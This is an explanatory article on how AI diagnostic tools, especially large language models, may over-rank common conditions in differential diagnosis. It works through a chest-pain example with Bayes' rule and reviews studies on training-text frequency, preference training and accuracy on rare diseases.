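# Bias Toward Common Conditions in AI-Assisted Differential Diagnosis, and the Work of Checking It

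## What a differential diagnosis is and how software extends it

A differential diagnosis, or differential, is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually ranked from most to least likely. Findings are what the clinician has learned from the patient's symptoms, medical history, physical examination and test results. Since the 1970s, physicians and programmers have built diagnostic decision support software, which proposes or ranks diagnoses for a clinician, who makes the decision. Most new tools of this kind use large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to predict and produce language.

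One concern about such tools is common-condition bias, which means ranking common conditions higher than the patient's findings and the true prevalence justify. Prevalence is the share of a population that has a condition at a given time. Recognizing this bias requires a correct ranking for comparison, so it helps to see first how a clinician arrives at one.

### How a clinician builds the list

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a cycle. The clinician takes a history, examines the patient, perhaps orders tests, interprets the results and forms a working diagnosis, which may be one condition or a differential. The clinician repeats the cycle until the remaining uncertainty is small enough to choose a treatment, which is often well short of certainty.

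Clinicians come up with candidate diagnoses mostly through pattern recognition, as the patient's complaint, age, and sex bring to mind diseases they have seen or studied. They then work out what else should be true if the patient had each disease, and check whether it is. Mandell, in *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies*, recommends giving each candidate a pretest probability, which is how likely the patient is to have the condition before taking into account the finding or test in question. Mandell also warns against forcing everything into one explanation. A breathless patient with chronic lung disease may have both a flare-up and a blood clot in the lung.

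The MSD Manuals' *Hypothetical Differential Diagnosis and Pre-Test and Post-Test Probabilities for Chest Pain* shows the cycle in an invented patient, a 50-year-old smoker with hypertension and diabetes. The starting probabilities are 40% for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle), 30% for chest wall pain, 20% for one specific type of heart attack, and 5% for a clot in the lung. Then the clinician learns that the patient has a painful, swollen leg, a normal heart tracing (ECG) and a normal chest X-ray, and the probability of a clot rises to 50%. After a CT scan and a blood test, it reaches 98%, and the clot becomes the diagnosis.

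### Bayes' rule and a running case

The standard rule for such revisions is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. In this form the rule is one multiplication:

post-test odds = pretest odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a finding as evidence. It is the share of patients *with* the disease who have the finding, divided by the share of patients *without* the disease who have the finding. A ratio of 1 leaves the probability of the disease unchanged.

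The pretest probability is less certain than the formula implies. According to the review *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, it is either the known prevalence of the disease or the clinician's own impression.

Later sections will return to the case of a patient who arrives at an emergency department with chest pain. The cause could be a heart attack or an aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery that lets blood force the layers of the wall apart. Suppose that of 1,000 such patients, 50 have a heart attack, one has a dissection and 949 have something else. These numbers are illustrative, but the ratio of heart attacks to dissections is realistic. *A Novel Tool for Distinguishing Type A Acute Aortic Syndrome* gives a yearly incidence of 200 per 100,000 people for heart attack and 3 to 16 per 100,000 for acute aortic syndrome, the group of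 conditions that includes dissection.

The patient reports that the pain came on suddenly, feels tearing and goes through to the back. If 40% of dissection patients report this and 2% of other chest pain patients do, the likelihood ratio is 40/2 = 20. The odds of dissection rise from 1:999 to 20:999, a probability of about 2%. The doctor then finds a weak pulse in one arm. If 30% of dissection patients and 5% of other chest pain patients have this sign, the ratio is 6, close to the 5.7 that *Current Understanding of Aortic Dissection* reports. The odds rise to 120:999, a probability of about 11%.

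| Illustrative probability of | On arrival | After tearing pain into the back | After weak pulse in one arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aortic dissection | 0.1% | 2% | 11% |
| Heart attack | 5% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Anything else | 94.9% | 93% | 85% |

When the patient arrives, ranking heart attack above dissection is correct and shows no bias, because heart attack is fifty times as frequent. After both findings, dissection is more than twice as likely as heart attack, so a tool that still ranks heart attack first has common-condition bias. This bias can come from the software's training material or its design, which the next section covers.

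Multiplying the two ratios assumes that, among patients with a dissection, those with tearing pain are no more likely than the rest to have a weak pulse, and that the same holds among patients without a dissection. Real findings tend to occur together, and when they do, the product overstates the evidence. Many diagnostic programs make this assumption anyway because it keeps the calculation manageable. *Counting Clues* (Jia, Pu and colleagues, 2025) gives the formula for a whole list of findings, in which the score of a disease is its prior probability times the probability of each finding given that disease.

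The absence of a finding also changes the odds of a disease, though often by less than one would expect. *Current Understanding of Aortic Dissection* reports that sudden chest pain that radiates has a sensitivity of 82.9% for acute aortic syndrome (the share of patients with the disease who have the pain) and a specificity of 70.7% (the share of patients without the disease who lack it). The presence of this pain therefore multiplies the odds of the disease by about 2.8. Its absence multiplies them by 0.24, which makes the disease much less likely but does not rule it out.

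The most probable diagnosis also doesn't settle what to do. At 11%, dissection is still improbable, but a sensible doctor would investigate it because it kills quickly and a CT scan can find it. A condition dangerous enough to be considered even when it is improbable is called a must-not-miss diagnosis. Mandell expresses the reasoning as a formula. Treatment is worthwhile once the probability of disease exceeds R/(B + R), where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and R is the harm of treating someone who does not. If a clot-dissolving drug saves 3 in 100 heart attack patients and kills 1 in 100 people treated by mistake, the threshold is 1/(3 + 1), or 25%. That 1 in 100 covers only bleeding inside the skull. Because the drug interferes with clotting, it is far more dangerous for a patient whose aorta is tearing, so a real chance of dissection raises the threshold for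 treating a heart attack.

### Frequent diseases and typical cases

The phrase "common presentation" conflates how frequent a disease is with how closely the patient matches its textbook description, which is what makes a presentation typical or atypical. Cases of chest pain include every combination of the two.

| | Typical presentation | Atypical presentation |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequent disease** | Heart attack with crushing pain that spreads to the jaw or arm | Heart attack in a woman who complains of abdominal pain or shortness of breath |
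| **Rare disease** | Aortic dissection with sudden, tearing pain that spreads to the back | Aortic dissection without pain, in a patient with sudden weakness on one side of the body |

The typical descriptions follow the MSD Manuals' *Some Causes of Chest Pain*. The atypical ones also matter in practice. The National Academies note that women are more likely to present with atypical symptoms, and *Current Understanding of Aortic Dissection* reports that 6.4% of dissections are painless.

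The two scales can mislead a clinician in opposite directions. The National Academies give the example of pheochromocytoma, a rare tumour whose classic signs are headache, sweating and a rapid heartbeat. When a patient with high blood pressure has all three, clinicians tend to overestimate the chance of the tumour because the close match makes them forget how rare it is. This is usually called base-rate neglect. The same chapter also uses that term for a clinician who settles on acid reflux because it is common, when the patient is having a heart attack. But that clinician has relied too heavily on the base rate, which is the human counterpart of common-condition bias.

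Swedish records show both scales in diagnoses made without AI. *A missed diagnosis of acute aortic syndrome is associated with ischaemic ECG* (Schönbeck, Björkelund and colleagues, 2025) reports 98 patients with a new acute aortic syndrome among 630,275 visits to eight emergency departments. The departments initially missed the diagnosis in 16 of them. In 7 of those 16, the working diagnosis was acute coronary syndrome, the common disease that dissection most resembles. The median time to the correct diagnosis was 19 hours for the missed patients and 2 hours for the rest.

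Two of the missed cases show the difference. One patient, aged 70 or older, had sudden chest pain radiating to the back and a known aortic aneurysm. This is close to the textbook picture of a dissection, but the working diagnosis was acute coronary syndrome. Another, aged 80 or older, had fallen and lain on the floor for a long time, had blood results that pointed to infection, and complained of no pain. The doctors suspected sepsis from a urinary infection, and an ultrasound of the heart revealed the dissection 71 hours later. Giving more weight to the findings already in the record might have been enough to catch the first dissection, but the second patient had few findings that suggested one. Software that corrects only for prevalence would therefore help with cases like the first and do little for cases like the second. Sixteen cases are too few to say how the misses divide between these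 types.

### Omission, commission and top-k accuracy

A differential can fail through an omission error, in which the correct diagnosis is absent from the list, or a commission error, in which a wrong or unsupported diagnosis is on the list or at its top. A list can contain both. If a tool lists heart attack, reflux and muscle strain, in that order, for a patient with a dissection, leaving out the dissection is an omission error and ranking heart attack first is a commission error. Commission errors lead to needless tests and sometimes to harmful treatment, while omission errors leave nothing on the list to prompt a second look.

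The usual measure of performance is top-k accuracy, also written Recall@k, which is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k entries. If a tool handles 100 cases, ranks the right disease first in 50, and has it somewhere in the first ten in 90, its top-1 accuracy is 50% and its top-10 accuracy is 90%. The choice of k matters a great deal, because a correct diagnosis in eleventh place counts as found if the screen shows twenty entries but not if it shows ten.

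Top-k accuracy doesn't penalise wrong entries listed alongside the right one, so it favours long lists. It also depends on which cases go into the test. Among the 1,000 illustrative chest-pain patients, a program that never listed aortic dissection could still score 99.9%.

### Three kinds of software

The oldest tools are curated knowledge bases. In the 1970s, a group at the University of Pittsburgh built INTERNIST-1, a program for internal medicine. Its experts scored how strongly each finding suggests a disease and how often patients with the disease have that finding. A successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), brought the same knowledge to personal computers in the 1980s. Massachusetts General Hospital's DXplain dates from the same decade, and Jia and colleagues describe it as an expert-designed Bayesian network that data can refine. Users of these programs pick findings from a fixed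 vocabulary and get a list of diseases with the reasons for each. Isabel, a British tool from the early 2000s, accepts short phrases in ordinary language and matches them against a database of disease descriptions.

A program with a curated knowledge base expands a differential by checking every disease in that knowledge base and listing those that fit the case, including ones the clinician had not thought of. It cannot suggest a disease that the knowledge base's editors left out.

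These systems were often accurate, but few clinicians adopted them. *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the low uptake to the interface, which reduced doctors to entering coded findings and waiting for an answer. Critics called this the "Greek Oracle" model.

Phenotype rankers are specialised programs, used mainly for rare genetic disease, that rank diseases or genes by matching a patient's coded findings to curated disease profiles. The codes usually come from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of abnormalities, and many rankers also accept the patient's genetic variants. An emergency department would not use one for new chest pain, but a clinic might use one later to find out why a tall 30-year-old with a dislocated eye lens had an aortic dissection. The answer may be Marfan syndrome or another inherited disorder of connective tissue. Phenotype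 rankers extend the differential to thousands of diseases that most doctors will never see, but they depend on someone having noticed and coded the right features.

With an LLM, the clinician no longer has to code the case and can type or paste a description of it instead. The model returns a differential in prose or as a list, usually with reasons and suggested tests. Some products add a search step. For example, OpenEvidence, a tool for medical professionals in the United States, retrieves material from journals and guideline publishers, and the model uses that material as well as its training to write the answer. The clinician can expand the differential by asking for ten causes instead of five, only the dangerous ones, or causes that would explain a finding that does not fit. The answer is not limited to an editor's catalogue, but nothing ensures that the model has gone through a catalogue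 before it stops.

Kesmen and colleagues object that an LLM used alone keeps no explicit probability for each disease, so a reader cannot check how much a given finding changed the odds. In their system, the LLM only translates between the conversation and a table of findings, and a separate module applies Bayes' rule. A reader can then check the arithmetic, but the system is again limited to the diseases in its catalogue. One of their knowledge bases covers 49 diseases.

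### How many clinicians use these tools

A brief from AHRQ, the US federal agency for healthcare quality research, describes the clinician's role as shifting from making decisions to reviewing AI output. In diagnosis, this shift has begun but is far from widespread. A later section covers the difficulty of reviewing AI output.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) drew responses from 1,692 US physicians in January and early February 2026. Its headline figure of 81% counts "awareness or use" of AI in practice, while 72% had built at least one use into their work. Only 17% used AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, compared with 39% who used it for summaries of medical research and standards of care. A doctor who asks AI what else can cause painless leg weakness might report either use, so 17% may be somewhat low.

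British figures are similar. *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,004 general practitioners. It found that 52% used generative AI in clinical practice, compared with 20% in a survey from early 2024. Of the 522 users, 145 (28%) used it for differential diagnosis, or about 14% of all respondents. Among users, 47% of locums (doctors who fill in at different practices) did so, compared with 21% of practice partners. The survey used a convenience sample from a website for doctors, so it may not represent the profession as a whole.

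Use can be much higher in a single hospital. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, by Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, surveyed clinicians who care for inpatients at a large public hospital in Atlanta in August and September 2025. Of 54 respondents, 36 used AI in clinical work, and 31 of those had used it to generate differentials, although the hospital had neither supplied nor endorsed a tool. Most did so in fewer than a quarter of their encounters.

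## How a diagnostic system comes to favour common conditions

Favouring common diseases is usually correct. Suppose that 70% of patients with a given set of findings have disease A and 30% have disease B. A tool that always answers A is right for 70% of them, and each time it answers B instead, its chance of being right falls to 30%. The tool's top answer is therefore right most often when it is the most probable disease given the findings, and that probability depends partly on how common the disease is.

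Ignoring base rates makes a tool less accurate. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of breast screening in women over 40, about 1% of whom have cancer. A mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of those test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 without cancer. Only about 7% of the women with a positive result have the disease, so a tool that ranked cancer first after every positive mammogram would usually be wrong.

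Ranking diagnoses correctly requires accurate prevalence figures for the patients the tool serves. A family practice, an emergency department and a genetics clinic see different mixtures of disease, so a ranking that is correct in one can be wrong in another.

### A formula for the bias

Common-condition bias is a departure from the correct ranking, and an extra exponent in Bayes' theorem can express it:

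P(d | x) ∝ P(x | d) × P(d)^a

Here P(d) is the prevalence of disease d, P(x | d) is the probability of the findings x in a patient with that disease, and ∝ means "is proportional to". When a = 1, this is the ordinary Bayes' theorem. The tool gives prevalence too much weight when a is above 1, which is common-condition bias, and too little when a is below 1, which is base-rate neglect.

If a common disease is 100 times as frequent as a rare one, but a patient's findings are 200 times as probable in the rare disease, the patient is twice as likely to have the rare disease as the common one.

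| Exponent a | Odds from prevalence, common to rare | Result after findings of 200:1 for the rare disease |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | Rare disease favoured 200:1 |
| 0.5 | 10:1 | Rare disease favoured 20:1 |
| 1 (correct) | 100:1 | Rare disease favoured 2:1 |
| 1.5 | 1,000:1 | Common disease favoured 5:1 |

The order reverses once a exceeds about 1.15, so a small excess is enough when the evidence only just outweighs the difference in frequency. In the chest pain case, the correct odds after both findings are 120 to 50, or 2.4 to 1, in favour of dissection. With a = 1.5, the odds become about 3 to 1 in favour of heart attack.

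The exponent describes a tool's output but doesn't identify the cause. A tool that weighs prevalence correctly but gives the findings too little weight can rank diseases in the same order. For example, raising P(x | d) to the power 2/3 gives the same ranking as a = 1.5, although the stated odds differ. There is some evidence that LLMs give findings too little weight. *BayesPath* (2026), which describes a system for reading pathology slides, cites earlier work in which LLMs departed from the probabilities Bayes' theorem gives and stopped updating too early as evidence accumulated. A model that stops updating early will tend to leave a common disease on top, much as a clinician does when anchoring on an early diagnosis. *BayesPath* also cites work on the opposite error, the double counting of related findings, which gives them too much weight.

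### Correct rankings that are still unsafe

Even a tool with a = 1 can produce a dangerous list, because ranking by probability leaves out what happens if a disease goes unnoticed. The tool could instead rank diseases by probability times harm, where harm means the damage that a timely diagnosis would prevent, so a fatal disease that no one can treat scores low.

The table describes the earlier patient with chest pain, after the report of sudden, tearing pain but before anyone has checked the pulses. It splits the 93% for "anything else" into muscle strain and reflux, and leaves out the remaining 13%. The harm weights are invented.

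| Condition | Probability | Harm if missed | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle strain | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Acid reflux | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
| Heart attack | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| Aortic dissection | 2% | 400 | 8 |

The two rankings are exact opposites. Even an unbiased list of the three most probable conditions would omit dissection, which ranks first when conditions are weighted by harm. Must-not-miss diagnoses are those that move up under this weighting.

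A dangerous disease can still rank low after harm weighting. Before the patient describes the pain, dissection has a probability of 0.1% and a product of 0.4, the lowest of the four. The order also depends on the weights, which are value judgments. If missing a dissection were only twice as bad as missing a heart attack, dissection's product in the table would be 4 and heart attack would rank first.

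The harm-weighted list scores poorly on top-1 accuracy, the usual test, because it puts dissection first and 98 of 100 patients like this one do not have it. The tool therefore loses marks for a sensible warning. Calling a ranking biased requires knowing whether the tool's task was to name the most likely disease or to prevent the worst outcome.

### How often diseases appear in training text

An LLM first learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. If descriptions of chest pain in that text are followed by "heart attack" more often than by "aortic dissection", the model learns to give heart attack a higher probability. These probabilities would be a reasonable substitute for prevalence if people wrote about diseases in proportion to how many patients have them.

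More common diseases don't always appear more often in training text. Jia and colleagues report counts from RedPajama, an open collection of about 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that imitates the training data of Meta's LLaMA model. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the motor nerves, appears about 338,000 times. Myasthenia gravis, in which muscles tire abnormally fast, appears about 172,000 times, although more people live with it.

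How often a disease appears in the training text can distort a differential in two ways. A rarely mentioned disease may get too low a starting probability, which is an error in P(d). The text may also contain too little about the disease for the model to learn which findings go with it, which is an error in P(x | d). Correcting the prevalence figures would fix only the first error.

The best-known comparison of training text, models and real prevalence looks at a related question, how diseases are associated with demographic groups. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) counted how often the names of 89 diseases appear near words for demographic groups in the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of English text. It then measured the probability that models from Pythia and Mamba, two families trained only on the Pile, assigned to sentences such as "[disease] patients are usually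 [group] in America". The paper ranked the groups for each disease by these probabilities and compared the rankings with official US figures for 15 of the diseases.

The measure of agreement was Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau was close to zero against real prevalence at every model size. The models mostly agreed better with the text counts, but only to a limited degree. For race and ethnicity, the group a model ranked first was often not the most frequent in the text, and for gender, larger models followed the text less closely than smaller ones. In a wider set of models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, none had a tau above 0.35, and the median was −0.05.

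Chen and colleagues therefore measured only how models fail to reflect real prevalence when linking diseases to groups of people. They did not test whether a model overrates heart attack relative to dissection. They needed access to the models' internal scores, so they excluded models available only through a company's interface, and the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) similarly compared links between disease and demographic terms in RedPajama with GPT-4's output and US prevalence, and it too is limited to links between diseases and groups of people.

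The claim that models miss rare diseases because these diseases appear less often in training text is mostly an inference. The review *Decoding Rarity* (2025) states that rare diseases are under-represented in general text collections and that models may therefore link findings to the wrong conditions. Kesmen and colleagues give the same explanation for a stand-alone LLM's weakness on rare diseases in their tests, but they did not measure how often each disease appeared in its training text.

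### Diagnosis by counting words

Jia and colleagues came closer to a direct test by building a ranker that uses only word counts. They tested it on 719 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with a patient description and five candidate diagnoses. GPT-4o first reduced each description to five short phrases, such as "double vision". A search program then counted how often each candidate diagnosis appeared in a text collection, and how often it appeared within 1,000 tokens of each phrase.

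The ranker puts these counts into Bayes' theorem. Write C(d) for the number of mentions of a diagnosis and C(d, x) for the number of times it appears near phrase x. The estimate of P(x | d) is C(d, x) / C(d), and the number of mentions takes the place of prevalence. For k phrases, the logarithm of the result is

score(d) = log C(d, x₁) + … + log C(d, xₖ) − (k − 1) × log C(d)

The last term appears because the formula divides by C(d) once for each phrase and multiplies by it once as the prior. The researchers add 0.001 to every count because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and they leave out phrases identified as absent in the description.

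One of the questions describes a 35-year-old woman with double vision, a drooping eyelid, and trouble climbing stairs and brushing her hair. The answer is myasthenia gravis, and one of the wrong options is multiple sclerosis, which appears almost nine times as often in RedPajama.

| | Myasthenia gravis | Multiple sclerosis |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions in RedPajama | 172,000 | 1.5 million |
| Near "muscle weakness", as a share of mentions | 29% | 1.8% |
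| Near "double vision" | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| Near "drooping eyelid" | 0.2% | 0.004% |
| Near "difficulty climbing stairs" | 0.04% | 0.003% |
| Near "diminished motor strength" | 0 | 0 |
| Score | −25.7 | −36.4 |

Multiple sclerosis appears near "double vision" twice as many times, but these appearances are a smaller share of its mentions, and it ranks last of the five conditions. In the earlier formula, a would have to be almost 6 for multiple sclerosis to overtake myasthenia gravis. That margin amounts to odds of more than 40,000 to 1, which is too large to believe. Three of the five phrases describe weak muscles, and the ranker treats each as separate evidence.

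The researchers compared the ranker with two LLMs, using counts from a collection that matched each model's training text. They used Dolma, the open collection OLMo Instruct 7B was trained on, and RedPajama as a stand-in for LLaMA 65B's training data.

| Accuracy on 719 questions (guessing gives 20%) | Word-count ranker | LLM | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma and OLMo Instruct 7B | 46.7% | 44.1% | 47.3% |
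| RedPajama and LLaMA 65B | 44.5% | 47.0% | 50.8% |

Neither difference between the ranker and the LLM is statistically significant. On 639 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the ranker scored 52.7% and OLMo 54.9%. The result did not depend heavily on GPT-4o, as the ranker still scored 44.0% on the US questions when a weaker open model extracted the phrases instead.

These results show that statistical associations in the text are enough to match the scores of these two models, so a score of about 45% on such questions is not evidence of reasoning beyond association. The results do not show that the LLMs reach their answers by counting. If the LLMs did, they and the ranker should succeed on mostly the same questions. With Dolma, both were right on 24.8% of questions, compared with the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated. The combined method keeps the LLM's answer if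 it is in the ranker's top three and otherwise uses the ranker's first choice. The gain from combining them is significant only for LLaMA, but it also suggests that the ranker and the LLM use somewhat different information.

The study provides little evidence about stronger systems. Jia and colleagues note that neither LLM is state of the art on this test, and a counting method that matches a weak model might not match a stronger one. The study is also only indirect evidence on common-condition bias. The researchers do not report whether the wrong answers favour often-mentioned diseases, and neither system could commit an omission error because each question supplied five options.

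### How the medical literature can push the other way

Medical writing also gives some rare diseases far more attention than their prevalence justifies. Doctors publish case reports about patients who surprised them, and few journals publish reports of ordinary reflux. A model trained on many such case reports could overestimate the likelihood of rare diseases.

In the chest pain case, heart attack is 50 times as frequent as dissection. If the training text mentioned it only 10 times as often, a model that used mentions as its prior would start from odds of 10 to 1 in favour of heart attack. The report of tearing pain, with its likelihood ratio of 20, would then put dissection ahead by 2 to 1, even though heart attack is actually still 2.5 times as likely.

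*One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) discusses RareArena, a 2026 benchmark that draws its cases from published reports. The benchmark's developers found that accuracy did not fall as diseases became rarer, but rose with how often a disease is mentioned in PubMed, the main index of medical research. A rare disease with a large literature may therefore be easier for a model to diagnose than a more common one that few people write about.

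Jiang and colleagues found lower accuracy for the rarest diseases in their own collection of patient records. They tried to separate the effect of rarity from that of exposure, or how much the models' training data covered each disease. They could not see the training data, so they used the number of patients with each disease in their collection as a proxy for how much had been written about it. When they compared diseases with equal numbers of patients, 95% of the accuracy gap between less rare and very rare diseases remained. A second comparison also left the gap intact, but it used only 13 matched pairs of diseases. The researchers conclude that these checks limit how much of the gap exposure could explain but do not isolate an effect of prevalence.

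They also argue that the models fail to use evidence they have been given, since a phenotype ranker does better on the rarest diseases with the same findings. But the ranker has a curated profile of every disease it ranks, whereas an LLM's training data may not have included enough about a disease for it to learn the profile. The ranker's success therefore shows that the findings can point to the right disease for a system with that knowledge, but not that the LLM had the knowledge and failed to use it.

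A more direct way to detect bias toward common or rare conditions is to compare how often a model diagnoses a disease with how many patients have it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Can LLMs Replace Clinical Doctors?*, using 336,920 records from one hospital. GPT-4, ChatGPT and Qwen1.5-72B each had to choose one of 193 diseases for every record. The models often gave a more severe diagnosis than the doctor had, such as stomach cancer instead of gastritis. Stomach cancer is much rarer than gastritis, so this error is the opposite of common-condition bias. For heart attack, the records contained 600 men and 600 women, but the models diagnosed it in 680 men and 340 women, which is too few patients overall.

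Zhao and colleagues measured these departures but not their cause. The models may favour severe disease because people write so much about cancer, or because later training rewards caution. All three models are also old now.

### Training on people's preferences

After the first stage of training, developers usually train an LLM on human judgments. People rate or compare its answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, with a penalty for moving too far from the "base" model. This can narrow the range of answers it gives, which researchers call mode collapse.

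Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute part of the narrowing to typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt, with both answers in each pair rated equally correct. Raters still tended to find the more typical answer, the one more probable under a base model, more helpful. The weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where zero would mean no such preference.

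*Verbalized Sampling* then derives what this does to a model trained on such ratings:

new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The number β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the model close to its base version. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1. If two answers are equally good and the base model gives them 80% and 20% of the time, a γ of 1.5 changes the split to about 89% and 11%.

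The exponent γ resembles a in the formula for common-condition bias, but a applies only to prevalence, while γ applies to the base model's whole probability, which already includes the findings. If the base model correctly favours dissection by 2.4 to 1 after both findings, γ = 1.5 raises that to 3.7 to 1. On its own, this sharpening leaves the order of the diseases unchanged, but it raises the leading disease's probability and lowers those of the alternatives, which leads to omissions at the bottom of the list.

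The order could change through the quality term. A rater who cannot tell which differential is correct may reward the one that looks familiar, which tends to contain familiar diseases. This is an inference. The typicality preference and the narrowing have been measured, but the tasks tested in *Verbalized Sampling*, such as creative writing, simulated dialogue and open-ended questions, do not include diagnosis.

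Other work also finds this narrowing but disagrees about its cause. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* argues that the penalty itself causes a model to overweight majority opinions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models should have chosen evenly among several options, they gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. If models behave the same way in diagnosis, a doctor who asks for the most likely cause ten times and gets the same answer has learned little about the alternatives. Asking once for several causes with their probabilities would be more informative.

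But later training does not always reduce the variety of a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that training on example answers can leave too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the data, though it also cites evidence that training on preferences reduces variety. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, two common methods of further training left the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's rankings of racial and ethnic groups almost unchanged. The rankings did change in the chat version trained on human feedback and in a version trained on medical text, but in neither case did they move closer to real prevalence.

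### Short lists

A differential diagnosis can include only so many diseases, so it leaves out the least likely ones. If the five most likely diseases account for 90% of patients with certain findings, even an unbiased model that ranks every disease perfectly will miss the correct diagnosis in the other 10% when it lists only five, and all of those patients will have a less likely disease.

A short list also turns a small bias into an omission error. Suppose that after the report of tearing pain, four conditions are more probable than dissection, so dissection belongs fifth. Just below it are a clot in the lung and an inflamed heart lining, each with a probability of 1% on arrival, ten times that of dissection. The tearing pain favours dissection over each of them by 20 to 1, which correctly puts it ahead of each by 2 to 1. With a = 1.5, the starting odds of 10 to 1 against dissection become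 about 32 to 1, and it drops to seventh. The doctor would still see it on a list of ten but not on a list of five.

Jiang and colleagues measured how much the cut-off matters in a related calculation. They asked whether small open models could be right in half of the tenth of very rare cases about which they were most confident, which requires a correct answer in at least 5% of all very rare cases. None of the eight models reached 5% when only the first answer counted, but four did when a correct diagnosis anywhere in the first five counted.

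In *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025), GPT-4o included the correct rare disease among its first five diagnoses in 56.8% of cases, using only a conversation about the patient's history. The misses in the other 43% had several causes. The model may have ranked some of the diseases sixth and lacked information about others, and some cases may have needed a laboratory result that no one had yet obtained.

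Longer lists also have drawbacks. The doctor must assess each extra entry, and *Verbalized Sampling* notes that the quality of an LLM's answers falls when a user requests too many in one prompt.

### Findings missing from the prompt

A tool can only weigh the findings it receives. If the doctor enters the tearing pain but forgets the weak pulse, the odds are 50 to 20 in favour of heart attack, and the tool is right to rank heart attack first. If the patient turns out to have dissection, that ranking will look the same as common-condition bias to anyone who compares it with the final diagnosis. To tell the two apart, a reviewer can add the missing finding and run the case again. An unbiased tool will then rank dissection ahead of heart attack.

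Software can also lose the decisive finding. The patient in the myasthenia gravis question became weaker after exercise and recovered with rest, the disease's most characteristic feature. GPT-4o left this out when Jia and colleagues limited it to five phrases, but included it when they set no limit. The ranker happened to get the answer right without it. In another question, the finding was included, but the ranker could not match its wording. The phrase "throbbing headache" never appeared near the correct diagnosis, hypertensive emergency, which ranked fourth. When the researchers added synonyms such as "pounding headache", the diagnosis moved to first.

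Information in the record can also lead a model away from the right diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues found that models tended to repeat disease names already in the record, so a mention of high blood pressure often led to a diagnosis of hypertension. GPT-4 had the highest score for this tendency, at 47 out of 100, compared with 26 for ChatGPT and 27 for Qwen. Common chronic diseases appear in many patients' histories, so this repetition would favour them, although the study did not test whether it does.

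Benchmarks probably understate the problem of missing findings. Jiang and colleagues point out that curators coded the findings in their patient records after the diagnosis was known, so the records may be fuller than those a doctor could enter at a first visit.

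## How accuracy changes as diseases get rarer

If LLMs favour common conditions, they should miss the diagnosis more often as diseases get rarer. Some studies find that accuracy falls steeply, while others find that LLMs far outperform physicians on rare and difficult cases. A steep fall would not prove a bias toward common conditions, because gaps in a model's knowledge or a correct use of prevalence could also cause it.

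### Accuracy by prevalence

Jiang and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown. They sampled 2,000 patient records from Phenopacket Store, a public collection of 10,374 cases covering 780 genetic diseases. Curators took the cases from published reports and coded each patient's findings using the Human Phenotype Ontology. The models received only the list of findings, such as seizures and short stature, and had to return five diseases with a stated confidence for each.

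The researchers sorted the cases by prevalence using Orphanet, a reference database of rare diseases. They called a disease "ultra-rare" if it affects fewer than 10 people per million and "less rare" if it affects at least that many. Orphanet documents a prevalence for only 372 of the 780 diseases, so the researchers analysed the rest separately. Even the less rare diseases are uncommon, so the study compares rare diseases with rarer ones and includes nothing as common as a heart attack.

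| Top-1 accuracy | Less rare | Ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 7–41% | 0.7–4.6% |
| Five medical models | 36–47% | 3.6–7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| The researchers' phenotype ranker | 31.4% | 25.6% |
| Exomiser (ranks genes, not diseases) | 21.2% | 13.3% |

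The eight small models could run on a hospital's own computers. Seven scored between 33% and 41% on the less rare diseases, and none of the eight scored above 4.6% on the ultra-rare ones. When the diseases were divided more finely by prevalence, one of these models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, was right in 45.8% of cases for diseases that affect 10 to 90 people per million, 18.2% for those that affect 1 to 9, and 0.4% for those that affect fewer than one.

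Accuracy fell much less for larger models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning kept almost half of its accuracy, and it was much more accurate than the researchers' phenotype ranker on the less rare diseases. On the ultra-rare ones it scored lower than the ranker, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its 22.4% accuracy on ultra-rare cases is slightly overstated, because it returned usable answers for only 849 of the 939 cases, and the other 90 were harder.

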